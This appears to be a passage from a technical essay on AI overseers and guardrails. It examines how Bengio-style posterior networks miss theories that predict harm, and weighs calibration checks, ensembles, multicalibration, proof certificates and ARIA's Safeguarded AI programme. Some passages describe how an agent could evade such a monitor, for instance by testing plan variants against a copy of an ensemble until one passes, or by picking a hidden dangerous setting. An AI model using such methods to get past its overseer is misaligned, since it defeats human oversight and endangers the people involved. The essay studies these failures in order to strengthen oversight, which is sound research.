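Bengio is also fairly relaxed about spurious modes, because a false theory that predicts catastrophe only makes the guardrail too cautious. But a false theory that predicts no harm can make it too lenient, because probabilities must add up to one and the false theory lowers the probability of the others. Suppose that after one quiet week the network produces a spurious fourth theory about the hospital folder, that it is empty, and gives it 90%. The average risk of deletion falls from 3.3% to 0.33%. The only-copy theory falls from 5% to 0.5%, below the 1% cutoff for the credible set. This kind of error is easy to catch, because the spurious theory keeps turning up in the network's samples and a program can compute its weight, which is far too low to justify 90%.

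Sampling from the network is unlikely to reveal a mode it has missed. If the only-copy theory has a posterior probability of 5% but the network gives it one in a million, an assessor needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Until it appears, the assessor sees only theories that the network handles well. Younis, Viviano, Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the training loss can look converged while the network is badly wrong about modes it has not discovered. Reaching a theory to which the network gives probability ε takes about 1/ε samples on average. If building the theory takes three steps that each have probability 0.001, that is already a billion samples.

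This happens even in trivial problems. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, trained a GFlowNet on a chain of 100 positions, where the only choice at each position is to stop or move on. The two ends of the chain each have about a third of the total weight. When trained on its own samples, the network soon learned to stop at the start, and needed about 190,000 sequences to discover the far end.

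### Dividing the cutoff by the error

We assume that the network's estimate of the posterior, q, sums to one and gives the true theory at least 1/r of its exact posterior probability. With r = 10, for example, the network can underestimate the true theory's probability by a factor of ten at most.

The original theorem requires a cutoff α below δP(T*), where δ is the accepted chance of failure and P(T*) is the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(T*). Whenever that holds,

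$$q(T^* \mid D) \;\ge\; \frac{P(T^* \mid D)}{r} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,P(T^*)}{r} \;>\; \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

As in the original proof, this is enough to keep the true theory in the credible set, provided that the guardrail ranks theories by q and uses the cutoff α/r. The theorem survives with the same δ. (If the network's estimates added up to 3 instead of 1, we would have to divide by another 3.)

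The bound holds no matter how much the network overestimates the true theory's probability or how wrong it is about every other theory. But nobody knows which theory is true, so in practice the developers need the factor r to hold for every theory that might be true.

Lowering the cutoff leads to more caution. If the top theory has a probability of 0.1, dividing a cutoff of 0.0005 by 10 raises the limit on the size of the credible set from about 4,600 theories to about 46,000. The lower cutoff also lets in more of the doctored theories that agree with all the data but predict disaster from something new. Each doubling of r allows the clauses added to these theories to be one bit longer.

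The factor also has to hold at all times. If there is a 1% chance that the network violates it at some point while the overseer is in use, the total chance of failure rises from 5% to at most 6%. A network that violates it on one query in a million is much worse, because at 100,000 queries a day it does so about once every ten days.

A guardrail also needs the probability of harm under each theory, and the network may underestimate that too. If it underestimates this probability by up to a factor of two, the developers have to halve the threshold.

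Researchers often report additive errors instead. If each estimate is within ε of the exact posterior, the true theory's estimate is at least δP(T*) − ε, which is useful only if it is above zero. With a prior of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, an error of 0.0002 is tolerable if the cutoff drops from 0.0005 to 0.0003. With an error of 0.0005, the network could assign the true theory a probability of zero, so no cutoff above zero would guarantee keeping it. For a true theory that takes 100 bits to write, the error would have to be below 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>.

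### What one omitted theory does

For example, a guardrail might have a cutoff of 0.0005. The true theory has a posterior probability of 0.002 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The network omits this theory and distributes that theory's posterior probability among the others, which all predict no harm.

| Guardrail | Threshold | With the exact posterior | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
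| Highest risk in the credible set | 5% | 90%, blocks | 0%, allows |
| Average risk | 5% | 0.18%, allows | 0%, allows |
| Average risk | One in a million | 0.18%, blocks | 0%, allows |

Only 0.002 of the probability has moved, and a probability of harm cannot exceed one, so the average changes by at most 0.002 whatever the other theories predict. The reverse KL divergence is also only about 0.002. Yet the highest risk in the set falls from 90% to zero, so the guardrail allows an action that will probably hurt somebody, even though the network is very accurate by both measures of error.

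At a threshold of 5%, the approximation error does not change the averaging guardrail's decision, but the guardrail allows the dangerous action even with the exact posterior.

A developer could respond by averaging with a much lower threshold, such as one in a million. The exact average is then 1,800 times the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action. But the network must now avoid missing much less probable theories. For example, a theory with a posterior of two in a million that predicts harm with probability 0.9 is enough to push the average above the threshold. This theory is at least 250 times less probable than any theory the credible-set guardrail has to consult.

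The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The error in an average risk is at most this distance. With a threshold of one in a million and a distance of at most 0.4 in a million, a guardrail is safe if it blocks everything with an estimated risk above 0.6 in a million. If the distance is one in a million or more, the guardrail can't safely allow anything.

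Relative error works better here too. If the network never underestimates any harmful theory by more than a factor of r, dividing the threshold by r is enough to compensate. But r is infinite if the network omits a harmful theory.

### Calibration on simulated logs

*Calibration* means that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. An assessor can check it without knowing the exact posterior, using the method that Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, refined:

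1. Draw a theory from the prior and use it to simulate a log.
2. Give the log to the network and draw, say, 99 theories from its posterior.
3. Choose a *test quantity*, such as the probability of harm from deleting the folder. Rank the original theory among the 99 by this quantity, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

The original theory is an exact draw from the posterior given its log. If the network is right, nothing distinguishes that theory from the other 99, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99. Ranks that pile up at either end indicate an error.

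However, uniform ranks don't show that the network's answers are correct. A network could ignore the log and always give the only-copy theory its prior, 25%. The folder is the only copy in a quarter of the simulated hospitals, so this network would be perfectly calibrated, even though the correct answer is 5% after a quiet week and 45% after a busy one. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) runs the check on 1,000 simulated datasets, one parameter at a time, and warns that the check cannot detect this failure.

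Modrák and colleagues found that a good remedy is to use the likelihood of the log under each theory as a test quantity. In their experiments, this exposed a sampler that ignored the data after a handful of simulations. When the sampler ignored only one data point out of 20, even 1,000 simulations showed only a small discrepancy, although the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. This is a problem for an overseer, because the one entry that matters may be among thousands, and the assessor doesn't know which one to test.

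They also prove that for any wrong posterior, there is a test quantity that detects it. That quantity is the ratio of the exact posterior to the network's, so an assessor who could compute it would not need the test.

Omissions of rare theories are also hard to detect. A theory with a prior of 0.002 generates about two of every 1,000 simulated logs, so if the network always omits it, only about two ranks in 1,000 will be odd, which is too few to notice. Errors can also cancel if the network's risk estimates are too high on one kind of log and too low on another.

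*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks calibration around the observed data. The method draws theories from the approximate posterior given the real data, uses each one to simulate further data, and reruns the inference on the real and simulated data together. The original draws should again have uniform ranks among the new ones. In one example, two versions of a statistical model both passed 500 rounds of the ordinary check, but each failed the new check on one of two datasets. For a trained network the procedure takes seconds, which is valuable because networks lack convergence diagnostics like those of older samplers.

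But the new check starts from the network's own draws. A method that misses a mode can stay consistent as data are added, although Säilynoja and colleagues think this very unlikely for a biased method. Suppose a network performs flawless Bayesian inference from a prior that omits the only-copy theory. It passes the check every time, because it never draws that theory or simulates data from it, and all its updates agree with one another.

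Other consistency checks can also miss the absent theory. An assessor can verify that the network's probabilities for two theories are in the same ratio as their weights, or that its answer doesn't depend on the order of independent log entries. The network with the absent theory passes both checks. *Signal from Structure* (2026) uses a proxy for total variation distance that takes less compute, called Flow Consistency in Subgraphs, which compares the learned and correct proportions within small groups of objects. This check can reveal a missing theory only if one of the groups contains it.

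### Comparison with a long Monte Carlo run

An assessor could instead run a random-walk sampler on a real log for a week and compare the result with the network's answer. If the sampler finds a probable theory that the network omits, the network is wrong. Agreement between them doesn't show that the network is right, because both may have missed the same theory.

Practitioners usually check whether a sampler has run long enough by comparing several runs from different starting points. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) explain in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* that this check can fail if all the runs start near the same peak, or if the statistics used to compare them don't distinguish the peaks. The number of effectively independent samples, another common measure, can be high even when the sampler has never visited an important peak.

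*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient convergence diagnostic works in every case. A random-walk sampler is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The diagnostic receives the chain's program and a correct upper limit on its convergence time. It has to distinguish a chain that is close to its final distribution by time t from one that is still far from it at a later time ct, and it may give either answer for chains in between.

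Certifying that a Markov chain converges quickly from every start can be as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Suppose the chain's states are the possible settings of the formula's variables. The chain jumps to a random setting from any setting that doesn't satisfy the formula, but stays put 999 times out of 1,000 at one that does. If the formula has no solution, the chain converges in a single step from any start. If it has one, a chain that starts at that solution will probably still be there after a hundred steps.

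Bhatnagar and colleagues show that diagnosing convergence is coNP-hard when the start is arbitrary, so an efficient diagnostic would imply P = NP. When the start is given, diagnosing it is at least as hard as any problem in the class SZK, which theorists also believe contains intractable problems. Without a practical limit on the convergence time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is harder still.

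A typical SZK problem is to decide whether two sampling programs produce nearly the same distribution or very different ones. So even if the long run has converged, comparing it with the network can be intractable. These hardness results are worst-case, and diagnostics catch many bad runs in practice, but a safety case can't treat a passed diagnostic as proof of convergence.

### Sandwiching the normalising constant

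A network that omits theories also underestimates the normalising constant, the total weight of all theories. In the earlier example with four causal graphs, the stuck network estimated the total as 3 when it was 12. If we could bound the total from above and below, we would know how much weight the network might have missed.

Lower bounds are easier to establish than upper bounds, because finding some theories with a lot of probability mass is enough. For an upper bound, *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) says that "one would have to demonstrate the absence of any additional probability mass", and it gives a way to do this for simulated data.

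The method starts from *annealed importance sampling*. The program draws a theory from the prior and brings in the evidence gradually, by raising the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1. At each stage it multiplies a running score by the ratio of the theory's new weight to its old one, then moves the theory with a few random-walk steps. The final score equals the true total on average. Since the score is never negative, the chance that it is at least 100 times the true total is at most 1%. But it can easily be far too low if the program never finds an important theory.

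On simulated data, the program can also run backwards. It starts from the theory that generated the log, which is an exact posterior sample, and gradually removes the evidence. The resulting estimate is very unlikely to be far below the total. When it nearly agrees with the forward estimate, the total is very likely close to both.

In the 2016 paper, Grosse and colleagues prove that the average gap between the logarithms of the two estimates is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the exact posterior. On a small grid with several separate peaks, the true sum was 1.84 and the bound was 2.31. On an easy grid, the bound was more than ten times the true sum, but still low enough to show that the sampler was working well.

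Their method applies to annealing samplers. For a network that can report the probability q(T) of any theory, the same idea gives a simpler test. Let w(T) be the theory's weight and p the exact posterior. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{w(T)}{q(T)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{T\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{w(T)}{q(T)}\right],$$

because the normalising constant cancels. The theory behind each simulated log serves as the draw from p, and the network supplies the draws from q. Suppose the network gives one in a billion to a theory whose posterior is 0.002. On one such log in 500, that theory turns out to be the generator, and its score is about 14.5 above what it should be. Averaged over all 500 logs, this adds only 0.03. The assessor should therefore look at the worst scores as well as the average.

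With real logs, nobody knows the theory that generated the data, so there is no exact sample to start from. Grosse and colleagues knew of no accurate upper bound for real data. They instead use what they call a heuristic, which is to fit the model's broad settings to the real data, simulate similar data from those settings, and check that the forward runs behave alike on both. If the real log comes from a compromised hospital and the simulated ones don't, the sandwich may be tight on every simulated log but irrelevant to the real one. As the hardness results suggest, no efficient method can give tight upper bounds for every log, because such a method would certify that formulas have no solution.

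### Planting theories and hunting for them

An assessor can save effort by choosing a dangerous theory instead of waiting for the prior to generate one. Suppose the assessor writes down a theory in which an intruder has replaced the backups, simulates a log from it, and gives the log to the network. Suppose also that the planted theory's weight is one fiftieth that of the theory the network rates most probable. The network should then assign the planted theory one fiftieth of the top theory's probability. If it assigns one fifty-thousandth, it has underestimated the planted theory a thousandfold relative to the top theory. This comparison comes close to measuring r directly, and it needs no normalising constant.

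GFlowNet researchers run a similar test when they count how many known solutions a network finds. Younis and colleagues used a genome-design task with 1,024 known best solutions. Their best method, which divides the space among 64 networks and passes samples between them, found 39% of the solutions. Sixty-four independent networks found 31%, and 64 that shared their training updates found 20%. All three methods used the same total number of samples. The task is deliberately difficult, and more samples would presumably find more solutions. But an overseer that missed 61% of the planted theories would be useless as a guardrail.

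Planted theories test the network only on what the assessor thought of. If the network misses none of 3,000 planted theories, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of theories drawn in the same way, but the agent's proposals may depend on very different theories. Developers can also train on the planted theories, on purpose or not, so assessors should keep some secret.

To find missing modes, Bengio proposes sampling theories from a second, more exploratory model and correcting the main network whenever it has assigned too little probability to one. Malek and colleagues built a version of this, in which a second GFlowNet gets extra reward for sequences where the main network's loss is high. On one sequence-generation task, their method found over 40 times as many valid solutions as the comparison methods. Bengio adds that the search can continue while the overseer is running,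 much as AlphaGo searches further before a difficult move.

Exploration works when the regions a search has already visited give clues about where to look next. The second network gets a high loss to learn from only after reaching a bad region or a similar one. In the experiments of Younis and colleagues, adding networks did not help any method when the few good regions were tiny and far apart, because the difficulty was reaching any of them. A theory that depends on a secret setting behind a one-way function is an extreme case, because the search gets no hint that it is getting closer.

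Finding a missing theory proves that the network was wrong, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it was right. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a missing theory if one existed, which we can measure by planting theories and checking whether the search finds them.

### Starting from everything humans have written

Bengio also proposes seeding the search with all the theories that humans have written down, especially in the scientific literature. The data would then eliminate the bad ones. He argues that the network could still miss theories, but only ones that humans miss too. If anybody could have predicted a harm from a plausible published theory, the overseer would have predicted it too.

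An overseer that has read the literature can describe a published theory by citing it instead of writing it out. Writing out a very complicated theory might take thousands of bits, but picking one of 100 million papers takes only 27, so even that theory gets a prior of around one in 100 million. A list of 100 million papers is also short enough to search completely.

Seeding is safest if the guardrail keeps the list outside the network, because a network trained on the literature may still give a theory almost no probability. A separate program can compute the weight of each listed theory and keep every one whose weight is at least α times the largest found so far. If the true theory is on the list and its posterior is above α, the program always keeps it, because no rival's posterior exceeds one. The guardrail then uses these theories along with the network's own. Even an incomplete list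 can only make the guardrail more cautious.

However, much of what an overseer needs to know is not in any library. The literature contains the general idea that a folder might be the only copy of something, but not the specific hypothesis that this folder is the only copy of some patients' allergy records. Somebody or something has to apply the general idea to each folder, account and machine in the building. Applying it to one folder at a time takes little computation. But harm may depend on several such facts together, and with 100 yes-or-no facts there are again 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.

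Each published theory also covers only part of the data. A paper on drug interactions assigns no probability to a server's access log, so the program can't compute the paper's weight without combining it with theories that cover the rest. Even choosing three papers out of 100 million gives about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations. The proposal also relies on reliable translation between human language and the overseer's language for theories. Bengio hopes to get this by training the system to favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into human language and back.

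Bengio concedes that the overseer can miss theories that humans also miss, and this gap matters more as the agent becomes more capable. He notes that if one network both proposes and vetoes actions, any theory it lacks is missing from both jobs. Such a system could not plan around a danger it had no theory of, though it could still run into it by accident. If the overseer is separate from the agent, the agent may well have found a theory that neither the overseer nor any human has.

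Seeding is probably worth doing anyway, because it covers the familiar dangers and takes modest effort. Developers could also use the list to test the network, by withholding a random tenth of the human theories from both the list and the training data and counting how many of the plausible ones the network finds by itself. If it finds only half of them, there is little reason to expect it to find a larger share of the theories that humans haven't thought of.

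## Consider targets weaker than the full posterior

The checks so far are based on the assumption that a guardrail needs the posterior or a close approximation to it. Something easier to obtain might be enough, such as a few separately trained networks, a forecaster with a good track record, or a proof that one particular action is safe.

### Ensembles of networks

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. A guardrail can average their estimates of harm or use the highest one. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* treats this as a form of Bayesian inference. The Bayesian prediction averages over every setting w of a network's weights, in proportion to its posterior probability, and people usually estimate that average from J samples:

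$$P(y \mid x, D) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} P(y \mid x, w_j).$$

Here x is the input and y is the output. If each trained network counts as one sample, an ensemble is a small version of this calculation.

AI safety researchers debated whether Bengio's 2024 plan for a cautious Scientist AI would improve on ensembles. One critic, who had worked on detecting AI systems that tamper with measurements, argued that an ensemble of N networks already amounts to N samples from the posterior, so it can put an upper bound on the probability of harm that exact Bayesian inference would assign, down to about 1/N.

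Suppose the theories that predict harm from an action have a total posterior probability of m. Then N independent samples from the posterior all miss them with probability (1 − m)<sup>N</sup>. This probability is 5% when m is roughly 3/N, and higher when m is smaller.

| Independent samples, none predicting harm | Upper limit on m, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
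| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

Ensembles of about four networks were common in this kind of research around 2021. Even if all four agree that an action is harmless, most of the posterior could still predict harm. (The critic cited Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a much looser limit of 3.9% for 1,000 samples. The limits in the table are tighter because they use the fact that the samples are unanimous.)

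A defender of Bengio's plan replied that a usable posterior would be much better than an ensemble, because developers could choose how improbable a theory has to be before the guardrail ignores it, and could vary this cutoff with the context. The critic answered that very low cutoffs are useless, because a guardrail with a low enough cutoff would block everything unfamiliar. It could not ignore the theory that harm occurs whenever a human wouldn't understand what is going on, since that theory is fairly simple and hard to refute.

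Whether the posterior is worth the effort then depends on how improbable such theories are. If adding this clause to the true theory takes 8 bits, the resulting theory has a posterior of up to about 0.4%. Any cutoff below that paralyses the guardrail, and an ensemble of 1,000 can already reach a cutoff of 0.3%. If the clause takes 20 bits, only cutoffs below about one in a million paralyse the guardrail, which leaves a wide range of useful cutoffs that no ensemble of practical size can reach. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer depends on the language the theories are written in.

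A trained posterior would also let developers sample theories that would explain a harm, by supposing that the action did harm, as Bengio wants to do. After one quiet week in the hospital example, the only-copy theory has a posterior of 5%, so it appears in about one in 20 ordinary samples. Given that the deletion harms somebody, the theory's probability is 0.03/0.033, or 91%. Even a theory with a posterior of one in a million would appear immediately if no other theory predicted harm. With an ensemble, developers would have to keep training networks until one happened to predict harm. However, the network that does this sampling can also have missing modes.

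### Are trained networks samples from the posterior?

Networks trained from independent random starts are independent of one another, given the data. But they are samples from the distribution that training produces, which may differ from the posterior, and the limits in the table apply to the probability of harmful theories under that distribution. If training finds harmful theories 100 times less often than sampling from the posterior would, the limit on their posterior probability for 1,000 networks rises from 0.3% to 30%.

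One reason to expect the two distributions to be close is that a simple function corresponds to many more settings of the weights than a complicated one, so Bayes' rule and ordinary training should both favour simple functions. But training follows the slope of the loss to a good fit and then stops. How often it reaches a region of weight space depends on how easy that region is to get to from a random start, while the region's posterior probability depends on its size and how well its weights fit the data.

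Pavel Izmailov and colleagues compared the two in 2021 on networks that classified images and film reviews. They sampled the networks' weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation and uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves instead of random steps. The ensembles' predictions differed from the sampler's, though by less than those of a standard variational method. The sampler may not have reached the posterior either. Its separate runs agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities for one set of images and 98% for the reviews, but some of the weights had clearly not mixed.

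Even perfect posterior samples can miss a theory that matters but has low posterior probability. Suppose the developers train the networks on cases where people could tell whether harm had occurred. Most of the networks might learn to predict what a person would report, and only 2% might learn to predict harm itself. An ensemble of four then has an 8% chance of including a network that predicts harm. It takes about 150 networks to raise that chance to 95%.

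The table also assumes that whoever chose the action didn't look at the samples first. Suppose theories holding 1% of the posterior probability predict harm from a plan. An ensemble of 300 networks misses all these theories with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. If an agent has a copy of the ensemble and tests about 20 variants of the plan on it, each dangerous according to different theories, it can expect one to pass. Drawing new samples for every ruling would prevent the agent from using its copy to find a plan that will pass, although each dangerous plan it submitted would still pass 5% of the time. Nobody can retrain 300 networks for every ruling, but an amortized sampler could draw 300 new theories quickly.

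Ensembles are still useful because they are simple and any member that predicts harm gives the overseer a reason to stop, but agreement among a few networks is weak evidence of safety.

### Forecasts that are right on average

Calibration by itself gives a kind of safety guarantee. If a guardrail allows only actions to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 5% or lower probability of harm, at most 5% of the allowed actions do harm. The guarantee doesn't require a list of theories or the assumption that the true one is on it.

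Calibration is also easy to achieve. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who learns each outcome and randomizes its forecasts can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events. This holds even if the events are chosen by an adversary who knows the method but not the random draws.

A method that works on every sequence can't require much knowledge of the world. If one deletion in 1,000 harms a patient, a forecaster who always answers 0.1% is perfectly calibrated. A guardrail that uses this forecaster with a 5% threshold allows every deletion, including one with a 60% chance of harming a patient. The guarantee holds because only 0.1% of the allowed deletions do harm, but the guardrail hasn't prevented any of that harm.

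An overseer that learns from outcomes gets no evidence about whether the actions it blocked would have done harm. It can observe the results of the actions it allowed, but if one of them causes a catastrophe, the evidence comes too late to prevent it.

### Testers with limited computing power

In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger requirement called *multicalibration*. Forecasts must be calibrated within every group in a large collection, which might include deletions of medical records, actions taken at night, and deletions of medical records at night. The forecaster who always answers 0.1% fails if deletions of medical records do harm more often than that.

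Developers can produce such forecasts by correcting an ordinary forecaster:

1. Search the family for a group in which some set of similar forecasts is wrong on average by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Shift those forecasts by their average error.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

A shift that corrects an average error of g in a fraction γ of all cases reduces the mean squared error by γg². The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so with a tolerance of 0.05 and groups that each cover at least 1% of cases, the procedure stops after at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 corrections. Searching for groups to correct may be the slow part. A program can check a list of groups one by one, but if the family contains exponentially many, finding one that needs correcting can be intractable too.

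Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generalised the idea in 2021 as *outcome indistinguishability*. A tester receives descriptions of actions, the forecasts and a list of outcomes that are either real or simulated by tossing coins weighted according to the forecasts. The forecasts pass if no tester in a given family, such as all programs below a certain size, can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones noticeably better than chance.

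Under this requirement, a good answer in the hard cases need not match the exact posterior. In an earlier example, every software update came with a secret setting hidden behind a one-way function, and one update in 1,024 would wipe the allergy records. Exact inference would recover the setting. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% for every update is far from the exact posterior, but passes every efficient test if the function hides the relevant bits, because the testers can't recover the setting either. So the hardness results for the posterior don't rule out this weaker target.

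An agent that deliberately chooses a dangerous setting still gets its update past the guardrail. Real outcomes then stop matching the forecasts, but a tester can notice this only after the records are gone.

Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for rare dangers. In the calculation above, the smallest set covered 1% of cases. If an agent makes a million proposals and 100 would be catastrophic, the forecasts for those 100 could be completely wrong without violating the requirement.

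### What the forecasting record shows

AI systems have become very good at forecasting ordinary events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

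This is good evidence that a system can forecast well without explicitly computing a posterior over theories, since bots of this kind generally don't. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one question in 100 concerns an event with a true probability of 1%, and the bots put it at 0.01%. Metaculus's usual scores are based on 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Underestimating the risk a hundredfold therefore lowers the bots' score by an average of 3.6 points on that question, or about 0.04 points per question overall, which is about a seventh of the gap that Wilson couldn't distinguish from zero. And 99 times out of 100 the event doesn't happen, so the bots score about one point better on that question than a forecaster who gave the correct probability.

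A forecasting tournament also doesn't include an agent that selects questions on which the bots are wrong.

### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

A plausible theory that predicts harm is a *witness* of danger. It can come from anyone, including a rival AI system that the overseer doesn't trust, because the overseer can check it. The check is fast only if the theory's weight and its probability of harm are quick to compute. But to allow an action, the overseer needs to know that no such theory exists, and there may be no short way to show that.

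The relevant class of problems is *coNP*, in which every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, "Is this formula without a solution?" belongs to coNP, because a solution proves that the answer is no. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that if NP and coNP are different, as most theorists believe, no system of quickly checkable proofs has a short proof for every formula without a solution. This assumption implies P ≠ NP. The same limit applies to proving that actions are safe, because we can turn any formula into a collection of theories in which some theory predicts harm exactly when the formula has a solution.

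AI systems have become extremely good at finding proofs, as the computer-checked results of autumn 2026 show. But better search cannot overcome the asymmetry in the worst case, because the asymmetry concerns the length of the shortest proof.

A better proof system can help in particular cases. For example, 61 patients can't each have a separate bed if there are only 60 beds, and a one-line counting argument proves this. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in *resolution*, a simple proof system that underlies many satisfiability solvers, the shortest proof of such a fact grows exponentially with the number of beds.

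The overseer can also require the agent to prove that its actions are safe, and block any action that arrives without a *certificate*, a proof that can be checked much faster than it can be found. Safe actions that have no short proof also get blocked, so the hardness results limit the agent's usefulness rather than anyone's safety. The agent can then choose plans that should be much easier to prove safe, such as moving a folder to an archive from which any nurse can restore it instead of deleting the folder.

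### How a certificate can cover many theories

*Branch and bound* avoids examining theories one by one. Bengio would prefer a neural network that constructs this kind of certificate to a sampling-based estimate, and he credits the approach to Dalrymple. Suppose 1,024 theories give different answers to ten yes-or-no questions about a folder, and the threshold for the average risk is 5%.

1. The program starts with all the theories in one group. Some might predict certain harm, so the limit on the average risk is 100%.
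2. It splits them by whether another copy exists. The theories with a copy have at most 90% of the posterior, and none puts the risk above 0.1%. Those without a copy have at most 10%, and may predict certain harm. The new limit is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.
3. It splits the theories without a copy by whether any ward uses the folder. If no ward does, they have at most 8% of the posterior and put the risk at no more than 1%. If some ward does, they have at most 2%. The limit falls to 0.0009 + 0.0008 + 0.02, or about 2.2%.

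The program can now stop, after considering three groups instead of 1,024 theories. The certificate lists the groups with a justification for each limit. In general,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{g} U_g H_g,$$

where U<sub>g</sub> is an upper limit on the total weight of the theories in group g, H<sub>g</sub> is an upper limit on the risk that any of them predicts, and L is a lower limit on the weight of all the theories together. As with the normalising constant earlier, the lower limit is much easier to establish than the upper ones.

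The method works well if theories that agree on a few questions also agree that the risk is low. In a hard case, the limits stay near 100% until the method has split almost every group down to a single theory. With 100 questions, that could take 2<sup>100</sup> groups.

Certificates often rely on a *sound overestimate*, a simpler model that allows everything the original model allows and possibly more, so if nothing harmful can happen in the simpler model, nothing harmful can happen in the original. For example, if an infusion pump's error multiplies the amount of a drug in the blood by between 0.98 and 1.02 each hour, a verifier can track only the highest and lowest possible amounts. After 24 hours, the upper limit is 61% above the intended amount. In reality the errors would mostly cancel, so this verifier may reject a safe dose.

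Other certificates use supermartingales, which appeared earlier in the proof of the harm bound. To bound the probability of ever reaching a harmful state, we look for a function V of the current state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. By Ville's theorem, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most the starting value of V.

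Suppose a ward's stock of blood rises by one bag each day with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3, and harm occurs if it runs out. Let V be 2<sup>−k</sup> when there are k bags. The average value of V on the next day is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{-(k+1)} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2^{-(k-1)} = 2^{-k},$$

the same as today. A ward that starts with ten bags therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever running out. Checking this takes one line of algebra and covers an unlimited future, with no sum over possible histories. Finding a suitable V for a complicated system can be very hard.

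### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

In the guaranteed safe AI scheme, the verifier is meant to produce such guarantees. The largest public effort to build the necessary tools is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the theoretical work, which includes new languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates, as well as a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates.

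The programme no longer aims at a gatekeeper for powerful AI. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director described cancelling the selection of a team for the next stage and widening the toolkit. The toolkit was meant for controlling physical equipment, and is now also meant to cover software, hardware, systems of several AI agents and even some informal knowledge. The new priority is to make society more resilient, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*.

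The current reasoning is that AI agents write software much faster than people can verify it, so fleets of agents should verify it too. In an open call, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software in eight-week sprints, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties under clearly stated assumptions.

These proofs are about software and don't bound the harm a general-purpose agent could do, but they could still make an overseer's job easier. Suppose a proof shows that the hospital's delete command always keeps a copy for 30 days and that staff can restore it at once. The only-copy theory then no longer predicts much harm, and the overseer can allow the deletion without working out what the folder is for.

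### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the guaranteed safe AI scheme moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. He makes this criticism as the maintainer of a popular software testing tool, and still sees verification as a useful part of a broader portfolio.

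The blood example shows how serious the objection is. If the stock is really as likely to fall as to rise, the ward will eventually run out with probability one, even though the proof that the chance is below 0.1% would contain no mistake.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. This is a good argument against trying to prove that a network is safe by analysing its weights. It has less force against a guardrail that checks a certificate for each action, because that check doesn't require analysing the network that proposed the action.

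Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection that testing depends on assumptions too. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. They also cite bridge engineering, where theory was an imperfect model of the world but still worth having. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

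Other proponents stress that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of verifying arbitrary ones, and that a proof of one property needs a model of only the things that affect it. This is a good answer for properties inside a system, such as a program never writing outside its own memory, but it is much less convincing for effects outside the system. Proving that a program's ordinary-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database would require a model of every database the program might contact. Biological effects are even harder to model. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that one proposal, which would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

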